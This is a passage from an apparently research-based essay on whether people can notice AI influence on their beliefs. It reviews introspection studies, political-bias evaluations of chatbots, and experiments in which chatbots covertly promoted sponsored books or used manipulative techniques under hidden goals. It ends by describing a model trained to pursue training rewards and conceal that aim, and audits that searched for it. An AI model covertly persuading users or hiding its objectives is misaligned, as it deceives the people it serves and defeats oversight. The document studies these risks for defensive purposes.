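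Such ideas make scattered facts seem connected, and they let people explain new events easily and pass the explanation on. Nguyen gives conspiracy theories and official scores as examples. The United Nations' Human Development Index reduces the quality of life in a country to one number, which is easy to use but hides many debatable choices. Here too, no one has to intend harm, because large institutions have good reasons to want simple numbers.

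Fairly direct evidence supports part of this argument. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or appears in a legible font. Nguyen presents the broader claim, that a feeling of understanding leads people to stop inquiring, as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. He also wrote before chatbots were widely used, so applying the hypothesis to them is an extrapolation.

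It seems a reasonable step. When Ruth's neighbour argues about stoves, he loses his thread and contradicts himself, which reminds her that there is more to find out. An assistant can present its six findings in a neat order with a confident last line. A good newspaper columnist can do this too, but an assistant can do it for any question Ruth asks.

Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach which found that ease of understanding is a useful guide to truth when most of the statements a person meets are true. In the case of the twenty findings, every statement Ruth read was true, so trusting each one because it was easy to follow would not have misled her about any of them, but it would not have protected her from the way the findings were selected.

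Nguyen suggests being suspicious of unusually satisfying ideas, as many people have learned to be of unusually tasty snacks. This is a good reason to check an idea but not to reject it, because an answer may be clear because it is right. He also expects the advice to go out of date. After people like him came to distrust slick corporate presentations, they started seeing many videos made to look homemade, and he now distrusts those too. He thinks this will keep happening, because any new shortcut gives somebody a new signal to fake.

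Some mistakes come to light even if nobody looks for them. Nguyen points out that people discover a bad theory of bridge building when bridges fall down, while moral questions and complicated social ones have no such obvious test. If Ruth is wrong about the soot, she may eventually find out from the council's measurements. But if a slanted answer has changed how much weight she gives to her neighbour's heating costs, she may never come across anything that shows it.

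### What other people can see

Ruth can send the assistant's answer to her sister as easily as she can repeat her neighbour's argument. Her sister will then see the same six true findings and will notice that others are missing only if she already knows some of them. Comparing the answers they each received would help more, but users don't normally see one another's answers.

Even if they do compare, the result is hard to interpret. A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary by chance, and they may also depend on small differences in wording or on what it has stored about each user. If Ruth's answer mentions five findings against stoves and her sister's mentions two, any of these could be the reason. Feeds are even harder to compare, because each one reflects months of a person's activity and few people keep a record of what they scrolled past.

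Newspapers have an advantage here because everyone who buys an edition gets the same text. Someone who was at the council meeting can write in to say what the report left out, and other readers know which report the letter is about. With personalised answers, the person who knows about the missing finding may never see the answer that omitted it.

### Checking an answer with the system that gave it

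Consulting someone else works because their mistakes are at least partly separate from the first person's. If Ruth asks the same assistant whether its answer was balanced, the mistakes may not be separate. The assistant can catch some of them, such as an error in a sum. But if its answer was skewed by which studies it tends to find or consider important, its check may be skewed in the same way.

Suppose an independent checker judges an assistant's claims correctly 80% of the time. It agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Another company's assistant may be less independent, because it may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose it repeats the first assistant's answer half of the time and otherwise judges as well as the independent checker. It then agrees with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a ratio of only 1.5.

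| Checker | Likelihood ratio if it agrees | Likelihood ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 1/4 |
| Repeats the first answer half of the time | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| Always repeats the first answer | 1 | It never disagrees |

The figures are invented, but the pattern in the last column is useful. The partly dependent checker disagrees only when it has judged for itself, so its disagreement is as informative as an independent checker's. Ruth should therefore raise her confidence only a little if two AI systems agree about the soot, but she has good reason to look further if they disagree.

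People's checks on one another are partly circular too. Nguyen gives the example of his wife, a chemist who analyses samples with software whose statistics she can't check herself. People choose experts by outward signs, such as a degree from a university they have heard of, and rely on institutions to vet them. But they also have to choose the institutions, again by signs that somebody can fake. Someone who trusts a fake institution may therefore follow its advice about whom to distrust much as other people follow a medical association's. Nguyen thinks such a person may have reasoned in good faith, and need not be lazy or gullible.

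Relying on one AI system makes this problem worse because all the checks can fail together. If an assistant answers Ruth's question, recommends her sources and gives her a second opinion, one bias can affect all three. Her neighbour, the local newspaper and her doctor can also be wrong, but they are less likely to all omit the same finding.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of isolation, and how badly this traps Ruth depends on which kind she is in. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side. In an echo chamber, they hear it but have learned not to trust it. Ruth's six findings put her in a bubble, and one good article about the others could get her out. Getting out would be much harder if the assistant had also convinced her that the council rigs its measurements, because she would then see a reassuring report from the council as more evidence of rigging. People also build echo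 chambers without AI, and Nguyen's main example is the followers of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh.

### Tools that drop out of attention

All these checks require Ruth to notice that something is influencing her. Some philosophers argue that a familiar tool can escape notice so completely that it becomes part of the user's mind. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells the best-known example, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga and Otto want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto, whose memory is impaired, relies on the address he has written in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers think Inga and Otto both believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, and that Otto's belief is partly in the notebook.

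If they are right, a wrong address in Otto's notebook is more like a false memory than a bad argument, because he doesn't debate with his notebook. According to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, one condition for counting the notebook as part of his mind is that he automatically endorses what it contains. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that a notebook is too easy to sabotage, since one of Otto's enemies could write false beliefs in it. Whether or not this disqualifies the notebook, it shows the danger of automatic trust. Nguyen makes a similar point about his phone's calendar. When it shows a meeting, he just goes, and he compares this kind of trust to an open pipeline into his thinking.

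Wheeler (2018) explains in *The reappearing tool* how people stop noticing the tools they use. A skilled carpenter focuses on the job rather than the hammer, and a blind person with a cane feels the kerb rather than the cane. Another device turns camera images into vibrations on a blind person's skin. With practice, users notice objects instead of the vibrations. Some can shift their attention back to the vibrations with effort, but then they lose their sense of the objects. Ruth may face a milder version of this trade-off when she writes to the council. She can stop to examine every suggestion from the autocomplete tool, but she makes no progress on her letter while she does.

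Wheeler worries about tools that classify things for their users. Researchers trained an image-recognition network to pick out cars, then altered some pictures too slightly for people to notice, and the network no longer recognised the cars. Such systems may therefore sort the world differently from the people who use them. If a wearable assistant labelled social situations and its user stopped noticing it, its labels might affect how she treated other people before she realised anything was wrong. If the assistant also counted as part of her mind, the labels might even count as her own unconscious beliefs. Wheeler concludes that designers should be wary of making such tools invisible in use, although they often treat invisibility as a mark of quality.

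This argument applies much better to some AI tools than to others. Wheeler himself thinks people are more likely to keep noticing an assistant they talk to than information that appears in their field of view. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports that Clark doubts whether Google counts as part of anyone's mind, because people evaluate what it returns. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, challenge the claim that a tool must vanish from awareness to count as part of its user's mind.

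This dispute matters little for inspection, because people can't check an influence while they aren't attending to it, wherever the mind's boundary lies. Autocomplete is the most worrying case, because it makes suggestions while people are busy with another task. A chatbot is easier to notice, but Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed that people don't always scrutinize its answers. Clark's point about Google may therefore not apply to a chatbot that gives a single finished answer.

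### Asking the same question a thousand times

Defenders of AI can reply that it is unfair to compare an entire environment with a single argument. A fairer comparison would be with everything else that shapes Ruth's opinions, much of which is also hard to inspect. Newspapers don't print a list of the stories they dropped. Her neighbour doesn't mention the studies he ignored, and may not know why he remembers the ones he does. Her feelings about wood fires may come from years of remarks at family dinners that nobody wrote down or would have called arguments.

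This reply is largely right. Selective evidence, unconscious bias and misplaced trust are much older than AI. A written answer from a chatbot is also easier to examine than most conversation, because Ruth can save it, ask for the source of each claim and come back to it the next day.

People can also test an AI system in a way that they can't test a human speaker. Ruth can turn off the assistant's memory and ask her question in several new conversations, saying in some that she supports the ban and in others that she opposes it. If the findings keep changing to match her stated opinion, she has evidence that the assistant's selection depends on it. She couldn't run this test on her neighbour, who would remember the first conversation and wonder why she had changed sides.

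Even a small bias becomes visible with enough repetition. Suppose someone asks the assistant the same question a thousand times and gets six findings each time. If it picked at random from the balanced set of twenty, the share supporting the claim would normally be between about 49% and 51%. A share of 55% would be well outside that range, although no single answer could reveal the bias. The Princeton test of ChatGPT's political answers applied the same principle on a smaller scale, repeating each question with the memory on and off.

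However, repetition can show how an assistant tends to choose but not whether it chooses well. If Ruth gets the same six findings every time, they might reflect a bias or come from the six best studies. To tell which, someone has to know what other studies exist and judge how much weight they deserve. Nobody can rerun the feed Ruth scrolled through last winter, and the company may replace the assistant's model before anyone can repeat a test. A test from a new account may also miss how the assistant uses Ruth's own history.

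The test also takes too long to be practical for one person deciding what to think about stoves. Ruth could probably read all twenty findings in less time than it would take to ask a thousand questions and sort the answers. The test is practical for a researcher whose results will serve many users.

### Who is worse off

Someone reading a single chatbot answer can usually check it for false statements and bad logic at least as easily as she could check a neighbor's remark. Omissions are harder to detect in the chatbot's answer than in a friend's account if she doesn't know the subject and looks nowhere else. A friend can also leave things out, but she probably has a better idea of which way her friend leans.

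The claim is much stronger for feeds and autocomplete. A feed may lead a reader towards a conclusion without ever stating it, and a suggested phrase such as "hurt working families" has no premises to test. The claim also holds for people who get their answers, sources and second opinions from the same system, especially on questions of value, where measurement is unlikely to expose a mistake.

For researchers, a distorted environment is often easier to inspect than a person's flawed argument. They can question an AI system under controlled conditions, as they never could Ruth's neighbour, and find biases that none of its users could see. But this requires running the system as users meet it, with its memory and personalisation, and a company can refuse them that access.

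## Can people tell when it is happening to them?

Ruth can't ask an assistant the same question a thousand times before she writes to the council, and she may not notice if it influences her, even if she thinks she would. Most people in the writing-assistant experiments thought they would notice too, although their opinions had shifted. Psychologists were studying this kind of confidence long before chatbots existed, and their results also give Ruth little reason to trust hers.

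### Reasons that sound right

One of the best-known demonstrations that people can miss what influences their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They had tried to influence the choice with scent and failed, but accidentally found that people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

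In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the average share of students who gave a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them, but these answers matched the real effect poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

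Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by naming a plausible cause, not by looking inward to find the real one. Their explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If Ruth drops her opposition to the ban because a chatbot tells her that the council will pay for her neighbour's heater, she will probably give that as her reason. She is much less likely to name a phrase that autocomplete offered her, or the order in which she read two articles, because neither seems capable of changing anyone's mind.

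People may not notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views and then moved towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. The control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. This may be why people who had used a biased writing assistant in the 2023 experiment also recalled earlier opinions that leaned in the direction of the assistant's bias.

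People will also defend a choice they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes, by sleight of hand, the other one, and asked for reasons. Participants missed most of the switches and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues lament that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offer this effect, "choice blindness", as a way to continue it.

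Someone who signs an AI-drafted letter could be in a similar position if a councillor asks her to explain it. But a preference between two strangers' faces is weak and easily forgotten, so the experiment is less informative about opinions a person has held for years.

People also tend to think that bias is mainly a problem for others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to common biases than the average American. One explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but themselves by looking inward, where they find no sign of bias. However, people can also miss an influence on others. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. Participants denied that the witnesses had affected them, and people who were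 only told about the experiments predicted that the witnesses would have no effect on anyone. Similarly, someone who doesn't believe that autocomplete can change minds will overlook its effect on other people.

### Doubts about the classic evidence

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

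Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that the stocking study also fails a test of relevance, because the researchers asked about position, which may not itself have caused the choice. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the pair they saw last. Position would then have affected only the order of inspection, and people who denied choosing by position would have been right. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers hold off on choosing the first items they see.

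*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. The distinction matters for theories of introspection but less for Ruth, because she has to know what caused her to change her mind to correct for an influence.

According to Uhlmann's summary in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Newell and Shanks argue more broadly that people turn out to be more aware of supposedly unconscious influences when researchers measure awareness better. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures limit the evidence but think Newell and Shanks understate how much of it remains. The reliability of a finding that people "did not notice" an AI system's influence therefore depends on how well the researchers' questions measured awareness.

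### Choosing a book from a persuasive chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) checked people's suspicions against a record of what the system had promoted. They asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers believed they would receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Since these books were no better than the others, people choosing without influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

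Participants used one of five shopping tools:

- a search engine that listed sponsored books first
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books
- the same persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels
- a persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between models. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then identified the books they thought the chatbot had favoured.

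| Tool | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

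Accuracy here is the share of the books people identified that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for detection, so the score for the persuasive chatbot is roughly

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or about 18%

The low score comes mostly from people who noticed nothing. Those who did notice something usually knew which books the chatbot was pushing. A person who identified one sponsored book and missed three others still scored 100%, so the score overstates how much people detected. It may also miss some detection, because someone who noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm for a book might have considered it honest advice.

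The persuasive chatbot was hard to catch partly because much of its influence came from how it described the other books. It attached warnings to them or described them flatly, while its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot played down the alternatives in either way, or when it told them a sponsored book suited their tastes. It rarely made outright false claims. A flat description doesn't look biased on its own, so a shopper has to compare it with the other descriptions to see the pattern.

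Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive. It treated the books more evenly, and its advantage over the search engine fell from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3. The detection score also fell by about half.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower when people received a warning about the promotion and saw labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not cancel the persuasion. The labelled and hidden-intent versions also ran about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, so comparisons with the original persuasive chatbot are slightly less reliable.

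Even with a warning and labels, 60% of people reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion didn't count as bias if the chatbot disclosed it.

### How much it means to notice nothing

The experiment can't directly measure how often people report bias where there is none, because every tool in it promoted some books. The two tools that did nothing more than place sponsored books first provide a rough estimate. About 11% of their users reported bias. The books that suspicious search users identified were sponsored only 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so many of these people were probably suspicious of shopping sites in general. If about 11% of people would report bias whichever tool they used, only half of the reports about the openly persuasive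 chatbot came from noticing the persuasion.

Ruth can use the same figures to decide how much weight to give her own impression. Suppose she is shopping with a chatbot and wonders whether it is trying to persuade her or only listing sponsored books first. The likelihood ratio of noticing bias is the share of people who reported bias with a persuasive chatbot divided by the share who reported it with the neutral one.

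| Ruth's impression | Likelihood ratio, persuasive chatbot | Likelihood ratio, persuasive chatbot with hidden intent |
|---|---|---|
| She notices bias | 22.3 / 10.7 = 2.1 | 14.6 / 10.7 = 1.4 |
| She notices nothing | 77.7 / 89.3 = 0.87 | 85.4 / 89.3 = 0.96 |

If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is secretly persuading her and she notices no bias, she should lower her estimate only to 49%. If she does notice bias, she should raise it to about 58%, though this is uncertain. Bias was noticed by 14.6% of people the chatbot was secretly persuading and 10.7% of people it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Her suspicion deserves more weight if she can say which books the chatbot is pushing, because people who noticed the hidden persuasion identified the books far more often than they would have by guessing.

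### Standing by the choice

Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five tools. The researchers then told everyone about the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points for each of the three persuasive chatbots, by 3.2 points for the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points for the search engine. About 152 users of the openly persuasive chatbot had kept their book. After learning the truth, 26 of them took the dollar, while 5 other users switched from the dollar to the book. People who had seen warnings and labels reacted just as strongly as those who had not, which suggests the disclosure had not made clear to them what the chatbot was doing.

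Salvi and colleagues take the results as evidence that the chatbots created genuine conviction. Most people did endorse their choice, but the test is lenient because it compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book they would otherwise have chosen. A chatbot could talk someone out of a novel she would have loved, and she might still prefer its substitute to a dollar. The figures also include people who had chosen unsponsored books. More than 60% of participants initially took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so many apparently didn't care much about their choice.

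### Underrating the summary

People who know that several sources influenced them may still misjudge which one influenced them most. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and finally the other. They rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings.

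The summaries came from Amazon, and the researchers reversed the judgements in them to produce a positive and a negative version of each. The reviews were also either positive or negative, so the summaries and reviews sometimes disagreed.

Reading order mattered most. An AI summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Among summaries read first, negative ones lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while positive ones raised them by about 0.3. Some of this gap may arise because people already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, which left less room for improvement.

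After each product, participants ranked the three sources by how much they had helped. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. This figure may be too low, because in about 28% of cases people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had influenced them more, and the total should also include any cases in which they correctly ranked the summary higher.

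Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. This is plausible, but their comparison between how helpful people found a text and how much it changed their opinions exaggerates the problem, because a text can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a negative summary lowers Ruth's opinion of a camera from 4 to 2, and she then reads four negative reviews and stays at 2. She could reasonably find the reviews more helpful than the summary, because they confirmed a claim she had no other reason to trust, but the comparison would count this as a mistake. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and treat it as exploratory.

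People had some insight into what had influenced them. They tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, with a correlation of roughly 0.2 for both the summaries and the reviews. That correlation is too weak for Ruth to rely on her own account of what changed her mind.

### What each measure of awareness can show

Asking people whether a system was biased, or whether it influenced them, is easy and works with any tool. But their answers depend heavily on the question's wording, as with the phrase "reasonable and balanced" in the writing studies, and on how suspicious they are in general. The two questions also measure different things. Someone may notice that a chatbot is promoting a book and still not know whether this affected her choice.

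Asking people which items the system favoured is more informative than asking a yes-or-no question, because researchers can check the answers and compare them with chance. In the book experiment, this revealed that search users who suspected bias were close to chance at identifying the favoured items. But the method tests only whether people noticed the promotion, and it works less well for a slanted summary, where the bias may consist of leaving out findings that the reader has never seen.

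Researchers sometimes ask people to rate a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and take equal ratings as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion, as Teng and colleagues did in their study of moral judgements. This is the weakest of these measures, because people can recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and like it just as much. A small study can also miss a real difference in ratings. With about 50 people each rating both chatbots, it can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more.

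Comparing people's accounts with their behaviour comes closest to testing whether they know what influenced them. Wang and colleagues did this for one product at a time. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues developed a more thorough version for choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. They used computer models to infer how people decided from their choices, and compared this with how people said they had decided. The same approach could measure the weight people give an AI system's recommendation and the weight they think they give it. It would require many choices from each person, so it suits shopping better than a single decision about wood stoves.

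### A test with honest assistants in it

In a better experiment, each participant would use an assistant for 20 short tasks, such as choosing a product or judging a local proposal from a summary. The assistant would treat both sides fairly in a random half of the tasks and favour one side, also chosen at random, in the other half. After each task, participants would say whether the assistant had favoured a side and, if so, which one, and they would earn money for correct answers.

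Including fair tasks would let researchers distinguish perception from suspicion:

sensitivity = share of slanted tasks reported as slanted − share of fair tasks reported as slanted

A participant who reported a slant in 8 of 10 slanted tasks and 7 of 10 fair ones would score 0.1. Someone who reported it in 4 slanted tasks and no fair ones would score 0.4, despite catching half as many slanted tasks. Because the slant would be assigned at random, researchers could also measure its average influence and compare that with how much participants thought it had influenced them.

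Repeated questions and payments would make people unusually alert, so this part of the experiment would measure how well they can detect a slant when they try. Another group should do one task, without any hint of what the study is about, and answer the questions afterwards. If the true reporting rates were 14.6% with a slanted assistant and 10.7% with a fair one, researchers would need about 1,140 people with each assistant in this group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as used each tool in the book experiment.

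Finally, people who did not take part should read the conversations and try to identify the slanted ones, for the same payment. If they did much better than the participants, that would suggest that absorption in a task stops people from noticing bias, and Ruth could benefit from showing her conversation to her sister. If they also failed, the bias would probably be too subtle for anyone to see in a single conversation, and Ruth could not be expected to find it by examining her own thoughts.

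## Can outside tests find the distortion?

If Ruth can't find a bias by examining her own thoughts, someone else may find it by testing the assistant. Testers can study what the assistant writes, measure how it changes people's opinions, or examine the model for aims it learned in training. These methods catch different problems, and some need access that only the company has.

### The same request from opposite sides

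A tester can ask an assistant for a letter supporting a ban on wood stoves and, in a separate conversation, for a letter opposing it. If the assistant writes three strong paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it favours a side. Someone who saw only one of the letters could not detect this.

An automated version of this test appears in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics, and the requests range from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria:

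- even-handedness: whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported
- opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a "however"
- refusals: whether the model declines the request

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These scores are averages over all the pairs, so a model could treat three of the 150 topics very unfairly and still score 98%. If wood stoves were one of the three, Ruth could get a very unfair answer from a model with a high score.

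The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between sides. The Claude models ran with their usual standing instructions, which tell them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

AI graders also need to be checked. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The AI graders may apply the rules more consistently than people do, or they may share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

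OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions. There are five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

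The highest average score for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A score of 0.138 means little on its own, because even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Comparisons on the same scale are more useful. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

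OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed signs of political bias. But most responses aren't about politics, and if 1% were, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. OpenAI's main test excluded answers that use web search, although choosing sources is one of the easiest ways to mislead someone with true statements.

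### Even-handed but wrong

Anthropic's three criteria do not include accuracy, so an assistant could support each of Ruth's letters with three invented statistics and still get full marks for treating the two sides equally.

An accurate assistant could also lose marks. If 14 of 20 findings support the claim that stoves cause most of the town's soot, an honest letter for that claim will have better evidence than an honest letter against it. A grader who expects both letters to have similarly strong evidence may count the difference as bias. Balance is a better standard for questions of value, such as whether to ban stoves.

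Mirrored prompts can also miss sycophancy. An assistant that tells both supporters and opponents of the ban that their case is overwhelming can pass the test, since it treats both sides alike. OpenAI's grader is more likely to catch this because it penalises answers that amplify the user's stance.

Testing accuracy requires questions with known answers, or an expert's list of the evidence a fair answer should include. Writing such lists for 150 topics would take far more work than writing mirrored prompts. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun its test on any model they can query. Only OpenAI can repeat the estimate from real ChatGPT traffic.

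### Asking again, and asking as someone else

Repeating a question many times reveals how an assistant tends to choose its evidence, but a rare slant can still escape. If one political answer in 1,000 is slanted, the chance that 500 randomly chosen questions will all miss it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61, or 61%

Some slants depend on who is asking. To look for them, a tester could open 40 new accounts, use a random half to tell the assistant that the user heats with wood, and then ask the same question about soot from all 40. Because the accounts are otherwise alike, a consistent difference in the answers must come from what the assistant was told about the user. The same method works for feeds if a script makes each account follow certain people and linger on certain posts.

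A script's few days of activity are a poor substitute for Ruth's years of scrolling, and a company may detect and block the script's accounts. The Princeton researchers who tested ChatGPT around the 2026 midterms avoided the first problem by sending their questions from volunteers' own accounts, but volunteers may differ from other users.

### Testing the effect on people

Measuring an effect on belief requires human participants and a control group. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in three countries. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on a policy, or on a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either read one-sided cards or talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option.

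With some participants, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. With the others, it had instructions to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or making things up. The table gives the share of people initially leaning the other way who changed sides.

| Subject | Read one-sided cards | Talked with a model that had a goal | Talked with a model told to manipulate |
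|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the conversation clearly changed more minds than the cards did. Most of that influence did not depend on the instruction to manipulate, which added only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In health, the instruction made a clear difference, and without it the model did no better than the cards.

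The choice of control group affects how dangerous a model looks. The control cards on health were written as reviews by other users, and they changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance. The model may therefore have looked weaker on health partly because it was compared with a more persuasive control. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

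Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did with real money, or money they believed was real. About 60% of those who had discussed the funds with the model staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In health, the model had no detectable effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Results from India usually differed from those in the US and the UK, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another.

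Counting manipulative techniques in transcripts would be much cheaper for developers than recruiting thousands of people. An automated judge found such techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies about policy when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. But appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. The judge was also right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched ordinary people's judgements only 57% of the time on a harder set.

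This kind of test detects influence whether or not participants notice it. In the policy studies, participants rated even the manipulative version 3.5 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective. But the test can't establish that people ended up further from the truth. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so there was no correct choice. Outside researchers can run similar experiments on any model they can instruct, if they can pay for enough participants.

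### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people and measure the difference in standard deviations. Chance alone will typically make the groups' averages differ by about √(2/n), which is called the standard error. At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This gives

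effect = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 15.7 / effect²

| Effect to detect | Size in SD | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Kalla's single open conversation | 0.36 | 121 |
| X's algorithm after seven weeks | 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| Kalla's eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | about 13,600 |

The covert effect is about a tenth the size of the open one, so detecting it takes more than 100 times as many people. With about 1,050 people in each group and no adjustment for their initial opinions, Kalla's experiment would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD. Finding no effect in a smaller audit would be even weaker evidence that none exists.

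Measuring people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs. If first and last answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the required number falls from 13,600 to about 4,900. Researchers can also reduce it by choosing people who are likely to encounter the influence. If only one participant in ten encounters it, the average effect is a tenth as large and the study needs 100 times as many people.

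Outside researchers who paid each participant £5 would spend about £136,000 on two groups of 13,600. A company with millions of users can assign that many to each version of a product in an afternoon. The company would still have to ask those users what they believe, because its usual records contain clicks and ratings rather than beliefs.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Comparing average opinions may miss a model that favours some interest only when a particular subject comes up. Auditors can look for such a model directly, and they practise on models in which other researchers have planted hidden behaviour.

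In one such exercise in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue high scores in training at the expense of what its developers wanted, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

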